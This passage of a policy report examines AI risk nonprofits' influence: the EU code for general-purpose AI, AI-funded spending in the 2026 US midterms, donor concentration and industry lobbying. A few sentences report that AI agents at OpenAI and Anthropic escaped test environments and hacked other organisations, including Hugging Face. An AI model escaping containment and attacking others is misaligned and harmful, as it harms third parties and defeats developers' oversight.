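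The chairs replied that other rules, including the EU's data protection and online platform laws and the AI Act's own chapters on high-risk uses, dealt better with these harms. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this, arguing that those rules were not written for risks that come from the model itself. The act is also ambiguous. It ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which suggests dangers that only the most advanced models pose, but it also lists harm to fundamental rights. A small model can discriminate as badly as a large one, so the two tests conflict.

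AI risk nonprofits do not seem to have asked for the change. The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank that also worked on the safety chapter, signed the protest letter alongside 5Rights and Article 19. But the critics have a point about the effect, since the emphasis on extreme capabilities gave companies a principled reason to drop risks they did not want to assess. The final version partly addressed the protest by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but discrimination is not among the four risks that all of them must assess.

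### Signatures, delays and the first investigations

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list, but they must still comply with the act if they offer their models in Europe.

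The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Other parts of the act have been less secure. In July 2025 the Commission rejected companies' calls for a delay, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later it proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Campaigners quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large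 tech companies* saw this as another victory for the industry. The general-purpose rules kept their date, probably in part because the Commission justified the delay by citing missing technical standards, and general-purpose models already had a code.

The rules' first serious test came in October 2026, when the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had attacked anyone in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January.

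Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. The exemption goes back to the Slovenian draft of 2021, which also tried to leave out general-purpose systems. Spain's 2023 draft would have required developers to deal with risks from selling or using a model. The final act adds risks from a model's "development", which gives the Commission a stronger case than the earlier wording would have. The EU's courts may have to decide where exempt research ends and development begins.

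## Election spending

Election spending is the newest route to influence and the only one aimed at changing who holds office. In the November 2026 US midterm elections, AI executives, investors and employees funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation, and the side that wanted stricter rules spent more.

### From donor to advertisement

Because charities must stay out of elections, a donor usually gives to a 501(c)(4), which does not have to name its donors. The 501(c)(4) can then pay a super PAC, which buys advertisements for or against candidates. A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but when its money comes from a 501(c)(4), the report names only that group. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing their sources.

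The Public First network, which wants stricter AI rules, is led by Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) uses FEC filings to trace the network's money. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that backs Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, one that backs Republicans. It gave another $1 million to a third super PAC, Public First PAC, which passed nearly all the money it spent to the other two. Voters who look up the donors behind a Jobs and Democracy ad will find Public First Action but can't find out who funds it.

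Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, more than five times what the Center for AI Safety spends in a year. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from using the money on elections. The gift can still make room for election spending paid for by other donors, because it helps Public First Action stay within the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work. If the group spent Anthropic's $40 million on other things and sent $24.3 million from other donors to its super PACs, elections would make up 38% of its spending. Without the $40 million, that share might have been too high. Anthropic's condition implies that other donors supplied the $24.3 million, and Public First Action does not have to name them.

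A network with this kind of backing is no longer a small nonprofit in the usual sense. Much of its money comes from Anthropic, which would have to follow the rules and which competes with OpenAI, whose president helps fund the other side. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic, OpenAI and the venture capitalists as AI industry donors, who together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms.

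### Leading the Future and its opponents

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Gage lists its largest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

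The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. Fairshake built a large fund, attacked a few opponents of the industry and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. Such a fund can affect even politicians it spends nothing on, because they may soften their positions to avoid becoming targets.

That threat brought in donors on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, said he did not want candidates to keep quiet for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, an AI safety research group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,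 gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC, according to a July report (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

Two newer groups set out to punish candidates. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4), with support from AI company employees and teachers' unions. Tomorrow Together, co-led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million of spending in October. Gage classes both groups as AI Populists, so their victories do not count as victories for the AI risk nonprofits.

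Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff objected. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, also report that another early donor, Ron Conway, regretted his contribution. Their newsletter, Transformer, is not neutral here, since its reporting reportedly helped cause the staff objections.

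Gage counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the two kinds of "pro-safety" group, using FEC data up to 6 November. These figures cover spending for or against candidates and leave out costs such as salaries. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 seats. Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats, much of it against other Democrats in primaries. On either count, AI money was about 2% of all outside spending on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts at $3.69 billion.

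### Bores and Wiener

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million for him, although Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies a figure closer to $13 million. The race accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

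Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had defeated the author of a law it opposed, but the winner wanted more such laws. Public First outspent its opponent but lost the race on which it had spent the most. Despite Lasher's views, the attack on Bores may have taught other state legislators that writing an AI law can keep them out of Congress.

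Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won his race in San Francisco in November. Public First had given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him a few weeks earlier. A Republican had no realistic chance of winning the seat, so the national swing to Democrats cannot explain his win. But Wiener had represented the city in the state senate for years and might well have won without the money.

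His election could still matter more to the nonprofits than any other result, because they have struggled to find members of Congress willing to write frontier AI bills.

### The November results

The table shows how the two networks did in the races that Gage singles out, leaving aside Leading the Future's safe seats.

| | Democrats they backed | Republicans they backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
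| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by the safety network. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did. Ricketts, the one Republican who won, also benefited from almost $13.5 million of cryptocurrency money spent against his opponent.

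All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost, and nine of them were Republicans. The groups' combined count of 11 targets includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both targeted him. Both groups acted late enough that they could see from polls which Republicans were at risk of losing. Guardrails Alliance began its push against candidates in competitive districts on 7 October (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), and Tomorrow Together announced its spending six days later.

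If each of the nine Republicans already had a 90% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time even if no one had intervened. At 75% each, all nine would lose about 8% of the time. The 90% and 75% figures are invented for illustration. In a year with a strong national swing, the races are not independent, so the chance of all nine losing would be higher.

A group can easily build a good election record by backing favourites. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

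### Testing the claim that money mattered

After the election Carson said, "We showed our might." Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, had set a stricter test in October. She said the election would show whether candidates who took AI money and opposed regulation lost, and whether people clearly understood the money as a central factor in their defeat. Several such candidates lost, but it is much harder to show that people clearly saw the money as a central factor.

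Democrats took both chambers of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) interprets the results as a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Those causes would have hurt Husted and the other targeted Republicans even without ads about AI. The Ohio race is also a poor example of spending swaying an election, because the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but Brown won.

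Few voters considered AI the most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Most voters in the NBC exit poll gave AI and data centres real weight, which is compatible with these results because a voter who cares most about electricity prices can also say that data centres were a major factor. Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI played a "small but meaningful role" by adding to wider worries about jobs, bills and corruption.

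Anger about data centres is a better-supported explanation than the PACs' spending. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to a report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Most of this happened without the safety groups. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won, although two Leading the Future super PACs had spent $4.8 million on Graham. The industry's money may have made the nickname more damaging, but Democrats also won in Texas and Kansas that night.

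Many of the PACs' ads did not mention AI. They may have helped candidates win, but they were unlikely to change voters' minds about AI and gave the winners no mandate on it. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that one Leading the Future super PAC praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also changed their message about Trump to suit the voters they targeted.

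The PACs also spent little in the races where they could have made the most difference. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The money that arrived in the last week would have raised that share, but most of the year's spending was in primaries.

The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat targeted by Guardrails Alliance, fits the claim best, since a swing to Democrats should have protected him. But local causes could also explain a single defeat. Curi found that the attack also drew warnings from some Democrats that opposing their colleagues could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

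### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would match each district where a PAC spent money with a similar one where it did not. The two districts should have voted alike in earlier elections, had the same kind of incumbent and seen similar spending by everyone else. Forecasts made before the PAC began spending should also have given the candidates similar chances. The researcher would then compare changes in the candidates' margins, because a candidate who lost by two points might have lost by four without the PAC's help, and a count of wins and losses would miss that difference.

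Even this test would miss small effects. Suppose a PAC attacked Republicans in ten districts, a researcher found ten good matches, and swings typically varied by three percentage points between districts. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups' average swings would be about 1.3 points (3 × √(1/10 + 1/10)). An effect of less than about 2.6 points would be hard to tell from chance, although it could easily decide a close race.

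Choosing races at random would measure the effect of PAC spending better than matching similar races. A PAC could list 20 districts it was willing to enter, spend in ten chosen at random and compare the results with the other ten. This would remove the bias caused by PACs preferring races they expect to win, but few donors would accept leaving a winnable seat to chance. No such comparison of the 2026 races appears to exist.

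Vote margins don't measure whether the money frightened or reassured politicians. That would require comparing what candidates said about AI before and after PACs entered their races. Leading the Future seemed to be less of a threat by the autumn. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who was hiring an AI specialist, even though he had co-sponsored a "kill switch" bill. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Safety donors can claim some credit if their money reassured candidates that they would have help against an attack, but public hostility to the industry could have had the same effect.

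### Votes in the new Congress

Nobody can judge the policy effects until the new Congress acts on the frontier AI bills that its predecessor leaves unfinished. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong legislation is now much more likely, and reported the morning after the vote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it would take 67 Senate votes. Public First supported Republicans to get both parties to take up AI safety, so their defeats hurt that effort even though the Democratic victory helped its cause.

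Democrats are also divided over AI policy. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that some want moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, some would start with the disclosure rules of California and New York, and others have adopted the safety groups' demand for independent audits. It quotes a party insider as saying, "There is no plan."

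## Funding concentration and accountability

Most AI risk nonprofits have no paying members and nothing to sell, so they depend on donations, and a few donors provide most of the money. *Longtermist Funders*, a largely machine-written wiki page from the EA Crux Project, estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies about $65 million a year, or 55% of all giving for AI safety. It puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, at $30 million, or 25%. These figures imply a total of roughly $120 million a year, much of which funds technical research rather than policy work.

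Other sources roughly confirm the two amounts, but the total is much less certain. Longterm Wiki lists $63.6 million from Coefficient in 2024. Tallinn's fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of that went to AI, or about $29 million.

### Six groups and their funders

It is hard to work out how much a group depends on one donor. The public copy of an American charity's tax return gives its income but leaves out donors' names. A grantmaker's database names the recipients, but it may list the full amount of a three-year grant under a single year. Donor-advised funds, which provided most of Horizon's 2024 income, hide the donor's identity.

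The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is an exception because it published a breakdown of its funding. Coefficient gave 89% of Tarbell's $26.0 million and Tallinn gave 8%, a combined $25.2 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave another 0.6%.

FLI's own money comes largely from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency that FLI valued at about $665 million. Nearly 98% of Tarbell's income therefore comes from three fortunes.

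| Group | Funder | Known dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell | Coefficient and Tallinn | 97% of income since 2022 |
| CSET | Coefficient | "Almost entirely" its funder as of 2023 |
| FLI | Buterin | Nearly all of its 2021 income |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient | A $36 million grant; exact share unknown |
| Horizon | Coefficient | Nearly $3 million for the first fellows; later share unknown |
| Center for AI Safety | Coefficient | $5.2 million in late 2022; share unknown |

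The figures for CSET, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety come from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Redwood's figure comes from Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The Center for AI Safety's grant equals about half of its 2024 income, but the grant came two years earlier, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

### The money from AI companies

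The pattern is changing quickly, though Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubles that increase to estimate $354 million for the full year. Another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to give $100 million, and Tallinn's fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million.

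Far more may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has also promised 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. According to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), early employees could have their donations matched three to one, and about half the staff take part in matching.

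Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Most of that will go to other causes, but if 1% went to AI safety, it would provide about $400 million a year, more than three times the EA Crux Project's estimate of current AI safety funding.

Berger's forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and it depends on what the shares are worth when the owners can sell. If Anthropic's value halved, the value of the 5% pledge would too. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, notes that effective altruism is still recovering from the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors until 2022. The funding also creates an awkward incentive. Redwood helped OpenAI investigate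 its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Stan points out that such outside scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny.

### No members to object

Union members and voters can remove the leaders they elect, but nobody outside a typical AI risk nonprofit can remove its director. A large donor can, however, force it to close by withdrawing funding. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) shut down when its usual donors declined to renew its funding, even though some congressional offices were asking it for proposals. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the opposite problem of answering mainly to its own board, since Vitalik Buterin can't take back his gift.

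The people involved also differ from the public they hope to protect. Fortune's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that such a uniform group will overlook harms that mainly affect other people.

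The nonprofits can reply that think tanks rarely have members either, and that elected officials still make the decisions. They can also cite a recent Politico poll, reported by Fortune, in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

This reply is only partly convincing. Polls show that many people share the nonprofits' fears, but not that they would choose the same remedies, and a group that answers to donors has no routine way of finding out which remedies the public wants. Some groups have tried to recruit public supporters. CAIP, for example, took student teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill in February 2025 and later had volunteers at 25 colleges. Green-Lowe argued that this gave it a credible claim to represent the public. But CAIP recruited those volunteers to support positions it had already taken, and the volunteers had no vote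 on those positions.

### Several voices, one funder

Suppose a Senate aide doubts that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and gives it a 20% chance. Four experts from different organisations then tell her that it could. If each would be twice as likely to say so if the claim were true, and they reached their views independently, she should become 80% confident. If all four are repeating one person's analysis, she has really heard one expert, and her confidence should rise only to 33%. (The numbers are invented.)

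Critics worry that officials think they are hearing independent views when the experts advising them share a funder. When Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET testified at the same Senate hearing in 2023, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding AI work at both institutions. In 2020 it had also given a grant for the work of Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security who later called for licensing of advanced AI. "It's all kind of hidden," Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico. The Washington Examiner has since made a similar criticism of Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) describes organisations that warn about AI with backing from the company's allies.

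RAND and CSET deny that donors influence their findings, and the Center for a New American Security says it takes no institutional positions. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said many grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe.

Grantees and other safety groups disagree in public. In Brussels, FLI and The Future Society wanted different rules for general-purpose AI, and Horizon fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims. Many people reached conclusions similar to the grantees' without receiving a grant, including the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

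A funder can create a misleading impression without dictating what anyone says. If 100 experts are evenly split on a question and a donor pays ten from one side to work in Washington, officials there will hear more from that side, even though every expert is sincere. Officials should therefore ask who funds the experts they hear from, and which experts with different views couldn't afford to come.

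### Donors with shares in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and their money has supported groups that want it and its rivals regulated. Rules with a fixed compliance cost favour big companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 4% for one with $500 million. An investor in the larger company could therefore gain from a strict law, even if the law costs that company money.

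Personal ties to Anthropic make the charge more serious. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario. Jason Matheny of RAND had just joined the trust that helps oversee the company.

Moskovitz has said he will put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, RAND described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee", and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. These statements address personal gain, but a more plausible concern is that a foundation that will have more to give if Anthropic prospers has a reason to want it to prosper, even if it sincerely plans to spend the money on others.

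The laws offer little support for the charge so far. SB 53's revenue threshold places its main duties on Anthropic and spares most start-ups. The charge fits the 2023 licensing proposals better, because they might have required a company to get permission before it could compete.

The nonprofits have also opposed Anthropic when its interests differed from theirs. Encode and LawAI were among the sharpest critics of the company's draft federal bill when it leaked in October 2026, and Anthropic promised to revise the wording on pre-emption. Their criticism is good evidence that those two groups are independent. Opposing the company will be harder for groups that come to rely on gifts from its staff, who could also be personally affected by the rules the groups propose.

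### Complaints from inside the movement

Green-Lowe thinks donors who worry about AI pay for too much research and too little advocacy. His example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Without these checks, a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen and order the parts by post. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the bill. Green-Lowe argues that when other organisations stay silent, Congress concludes that experts don't consider the problem urgent.

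He was asking for money when he wrote this, and CAIP's donors may simply have doubted that it would succeed, given that no member of Congress had introduced its model bill. Tax law also encourages donors to fund research, since a private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying. But these points don't easily explain his example, because an endorsement takes only a few hours of staff time, and a field with tens of millions of dollars a year produced one endorsement.

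Advocacy has more money now, and the AI policy writer Leicht worries in *The Flood* about how few organisations are ready to receive it. Leicht argued in mid-2026 that a handful of groups had committed the whole movement to one plan, which was to defeat early compromises in Congress, wait for a better offer, and ally with unions, child-safety groups and populists who would never trade away state laws for a federal safety law.

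Leicht's main evidence is the treatment of the Great American AI Act, the June draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan, one of which ignored the draft's safety provisions and ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht asks what a politician who cared about AI safety but disliked the coalition's other causes would learn from that. He wants separate organisations that can speak to national security conservatives, pro-technology moderates and left-wing populists in their own terms, even if the organisations sometimes fight each other.

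Leicht admits he liked the draft. He also takes seriously the argument for concentrating the money, which is that splitting it is wasteful if Democrats are the party that will regulate AI and no Democrat can win against labour and child-safety groups.

Events since then have favoured the plan Leicht criticised. The three main bills of December would not override stronger state laws, so the groups that held out were offered better terms. But only one of the three has a Republican backer, so his warning that a law will need support from several political camps still looks sound.

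He and Green-Lowe want different things from donors, but both describe a small market. When a few grantmakers reject a plan, its author has almost nowhere else to seek funding.

### Sacks, OpenAI and Congress

The nonprofits' opponents have used these criticisms since 2025. In October of that year, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to pursue "regulatory capture," in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws. Anthropic did lobby for state rules and endorse SB 53, but Encode and the bill's other sponsors were working on it months before that endorsement. Sacks also did not show that the company would gain more from the law than it would lose.

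In August 2025, during its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). On 19 August, a man arrived with legal papers at the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*). Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* counts at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, six of which had no part in the case. OpenAI sought the identities of their donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

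OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. He noted that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and said that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called it intimidation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gets conspiracy brained, sues nonprofits* reports that he had no such documents to hand over.

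The subpoenas do not appear to have uncovered any money from Musk or Meta. Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had criticised his AI company too. He also said insurers had refused to cover the group after reading about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Whatever OpenAI intended, the episode showed how easily a large company can disrupt a group with one employee.

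Congressional Republicans have mostly asked other people to investigate:

- In late 2024 Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. GovAI is British. It had helped to host a conference in San Francisco and had lobbied American officials, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). GovAI denied doing anything wrong, as Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy* reports.
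- As committee chairman from January 2025, Cruz demanded answers from the Future of Privacy Forum about federal grants and its work on a Texas AI bill, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes. The forum works mainly on privacy.
- In July 2026 six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked campaigns against American AI. Their letter, from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), concentrates on China and opposition to data centres, and does not name an AI risk nonprofit. One signatory was Nathaniel Moran, who has his own bill on AI incidents.
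- Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign influence and "billionaire-backed activism" against AI, according to Grant County Beat's *PTF report spurs congressional calls for FBI investigation into foreign donors*. The account comes from the pressure group whose report they cited.

None of these requests appears to have led to a public finding against an AI risk nonprofit. In September 2026 the administration criticized effective altruism directly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Neither statement showed who funds whom. Fortune reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began.

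### What the industry spends

Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This figure only roughly measures the AI industry's own spending, because it includes clients who oppose AI companies, such as the record labels' trade association, and counts the whole fee when a client hired a firm for several issues. It also leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists, who account for much of the industry's lobbying spending.

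Company reports fill part of the gap, though they cover every subject the company lobbies on. In 2025 Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying, Alphabet $13.1 million, Microsoft $9.4 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic spent $3.1 million that year and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

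Technology companies' lobbying spending kept rising. Eleven companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Six of the leading companies employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (Schwellenbach, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Semafor's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That is more than eleven times what a charity the size of the Center for AI Safety may spend on lobbying in a year.

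Anthropic lobbies on safety standards and has supported some rules, and the groups that wanted stricter regulation outspent their opponents on the midterms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore overstated the imbalance when he told Schwellenbach that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

A smaller sum can also have more effect if it is all spent on one subject. Axios lists four main topics for Meta's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026: children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency and energy. If Meta had divided its $5.99 million for the quarter equally among them, about $1.5 million would have gone to AI transparency, a rate of about $6 million a year. Coefficient's first grant to CSET averaged $11 million a year for research on technology and security alone.

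Expertise is also scarce. Thousands of lobbyists know Congress, but very few people in 2023 could explain how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a donor could hire a good share of them for a few million dollars. The same sum would have little influence in a debate about taxes or health care. The critics' worry about dominance is therefore reasonable for technical questions, such as what an audit should contain, but less reasonable for a vote in Congress, where members also hear from companies, unions and constituents.

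### Remedies

Donor disclosure would help officials judge whether experts from different groups are independent of one another. If groups had to name anyone who gave more than 5% of their income, Tarbell would have to name only two donors, who supplied 97% of its money. The House already requires outside witnesses to declare federal grants and money from foreign governments, and could extend the rule to large private donors. Hostile officials and companies could misuse the names, and OpenAI has already demanded donor lists. A high threshold would limit the harm, since small donors would stay private and Coefficient's role is already public.

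Conflict-of-interest rules could separate grantmakers' investments from their grant decisions. Ian Hogarth gave up holdings that conflicted with his job when he took charge of the British taskforce. A grantmaker with AI shares could sell them, or let people without such shares decide on policy grants. Tallinn's fund already uses panels of outside recommenders, though he still supplies the money. According to Olson, Anthropic says the shares in its public benefit fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. If the company uses the narrow legal meaning of lobbying, the shares could still pay for research, fellowships and much of the advice that nonprofits give to agencies.

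Coefficient itself argues that the field needs more donors, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. Established foundations have begun to contribute modest amounts. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 over two years for meetings between scientists from different countries.

An organisation's donors can be numerous and still get their money from the same source. The research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters. They include Coefficient, CSET, which Coefficient largely funds, and a fund backed by an association of AI companies. Hundreds of donors from Anthropic would be a broader group than one billionaire, but they would have the same employer and their wealth would depend on its share price.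 Leicht's plan for many separate organisations would produce more varied strategies, but the organisations could still depend on the same sources of money.

**Membership** would give outsiders real power over a group if members could elect its board, but it would be hard to fund a group through dues. At $50 a year each, the Center for AI Safety would need 144,000 members to cover its budget. Members might also push a group towards popular subjects and away from computing thresholds and audit standards, which few people would pay to support.

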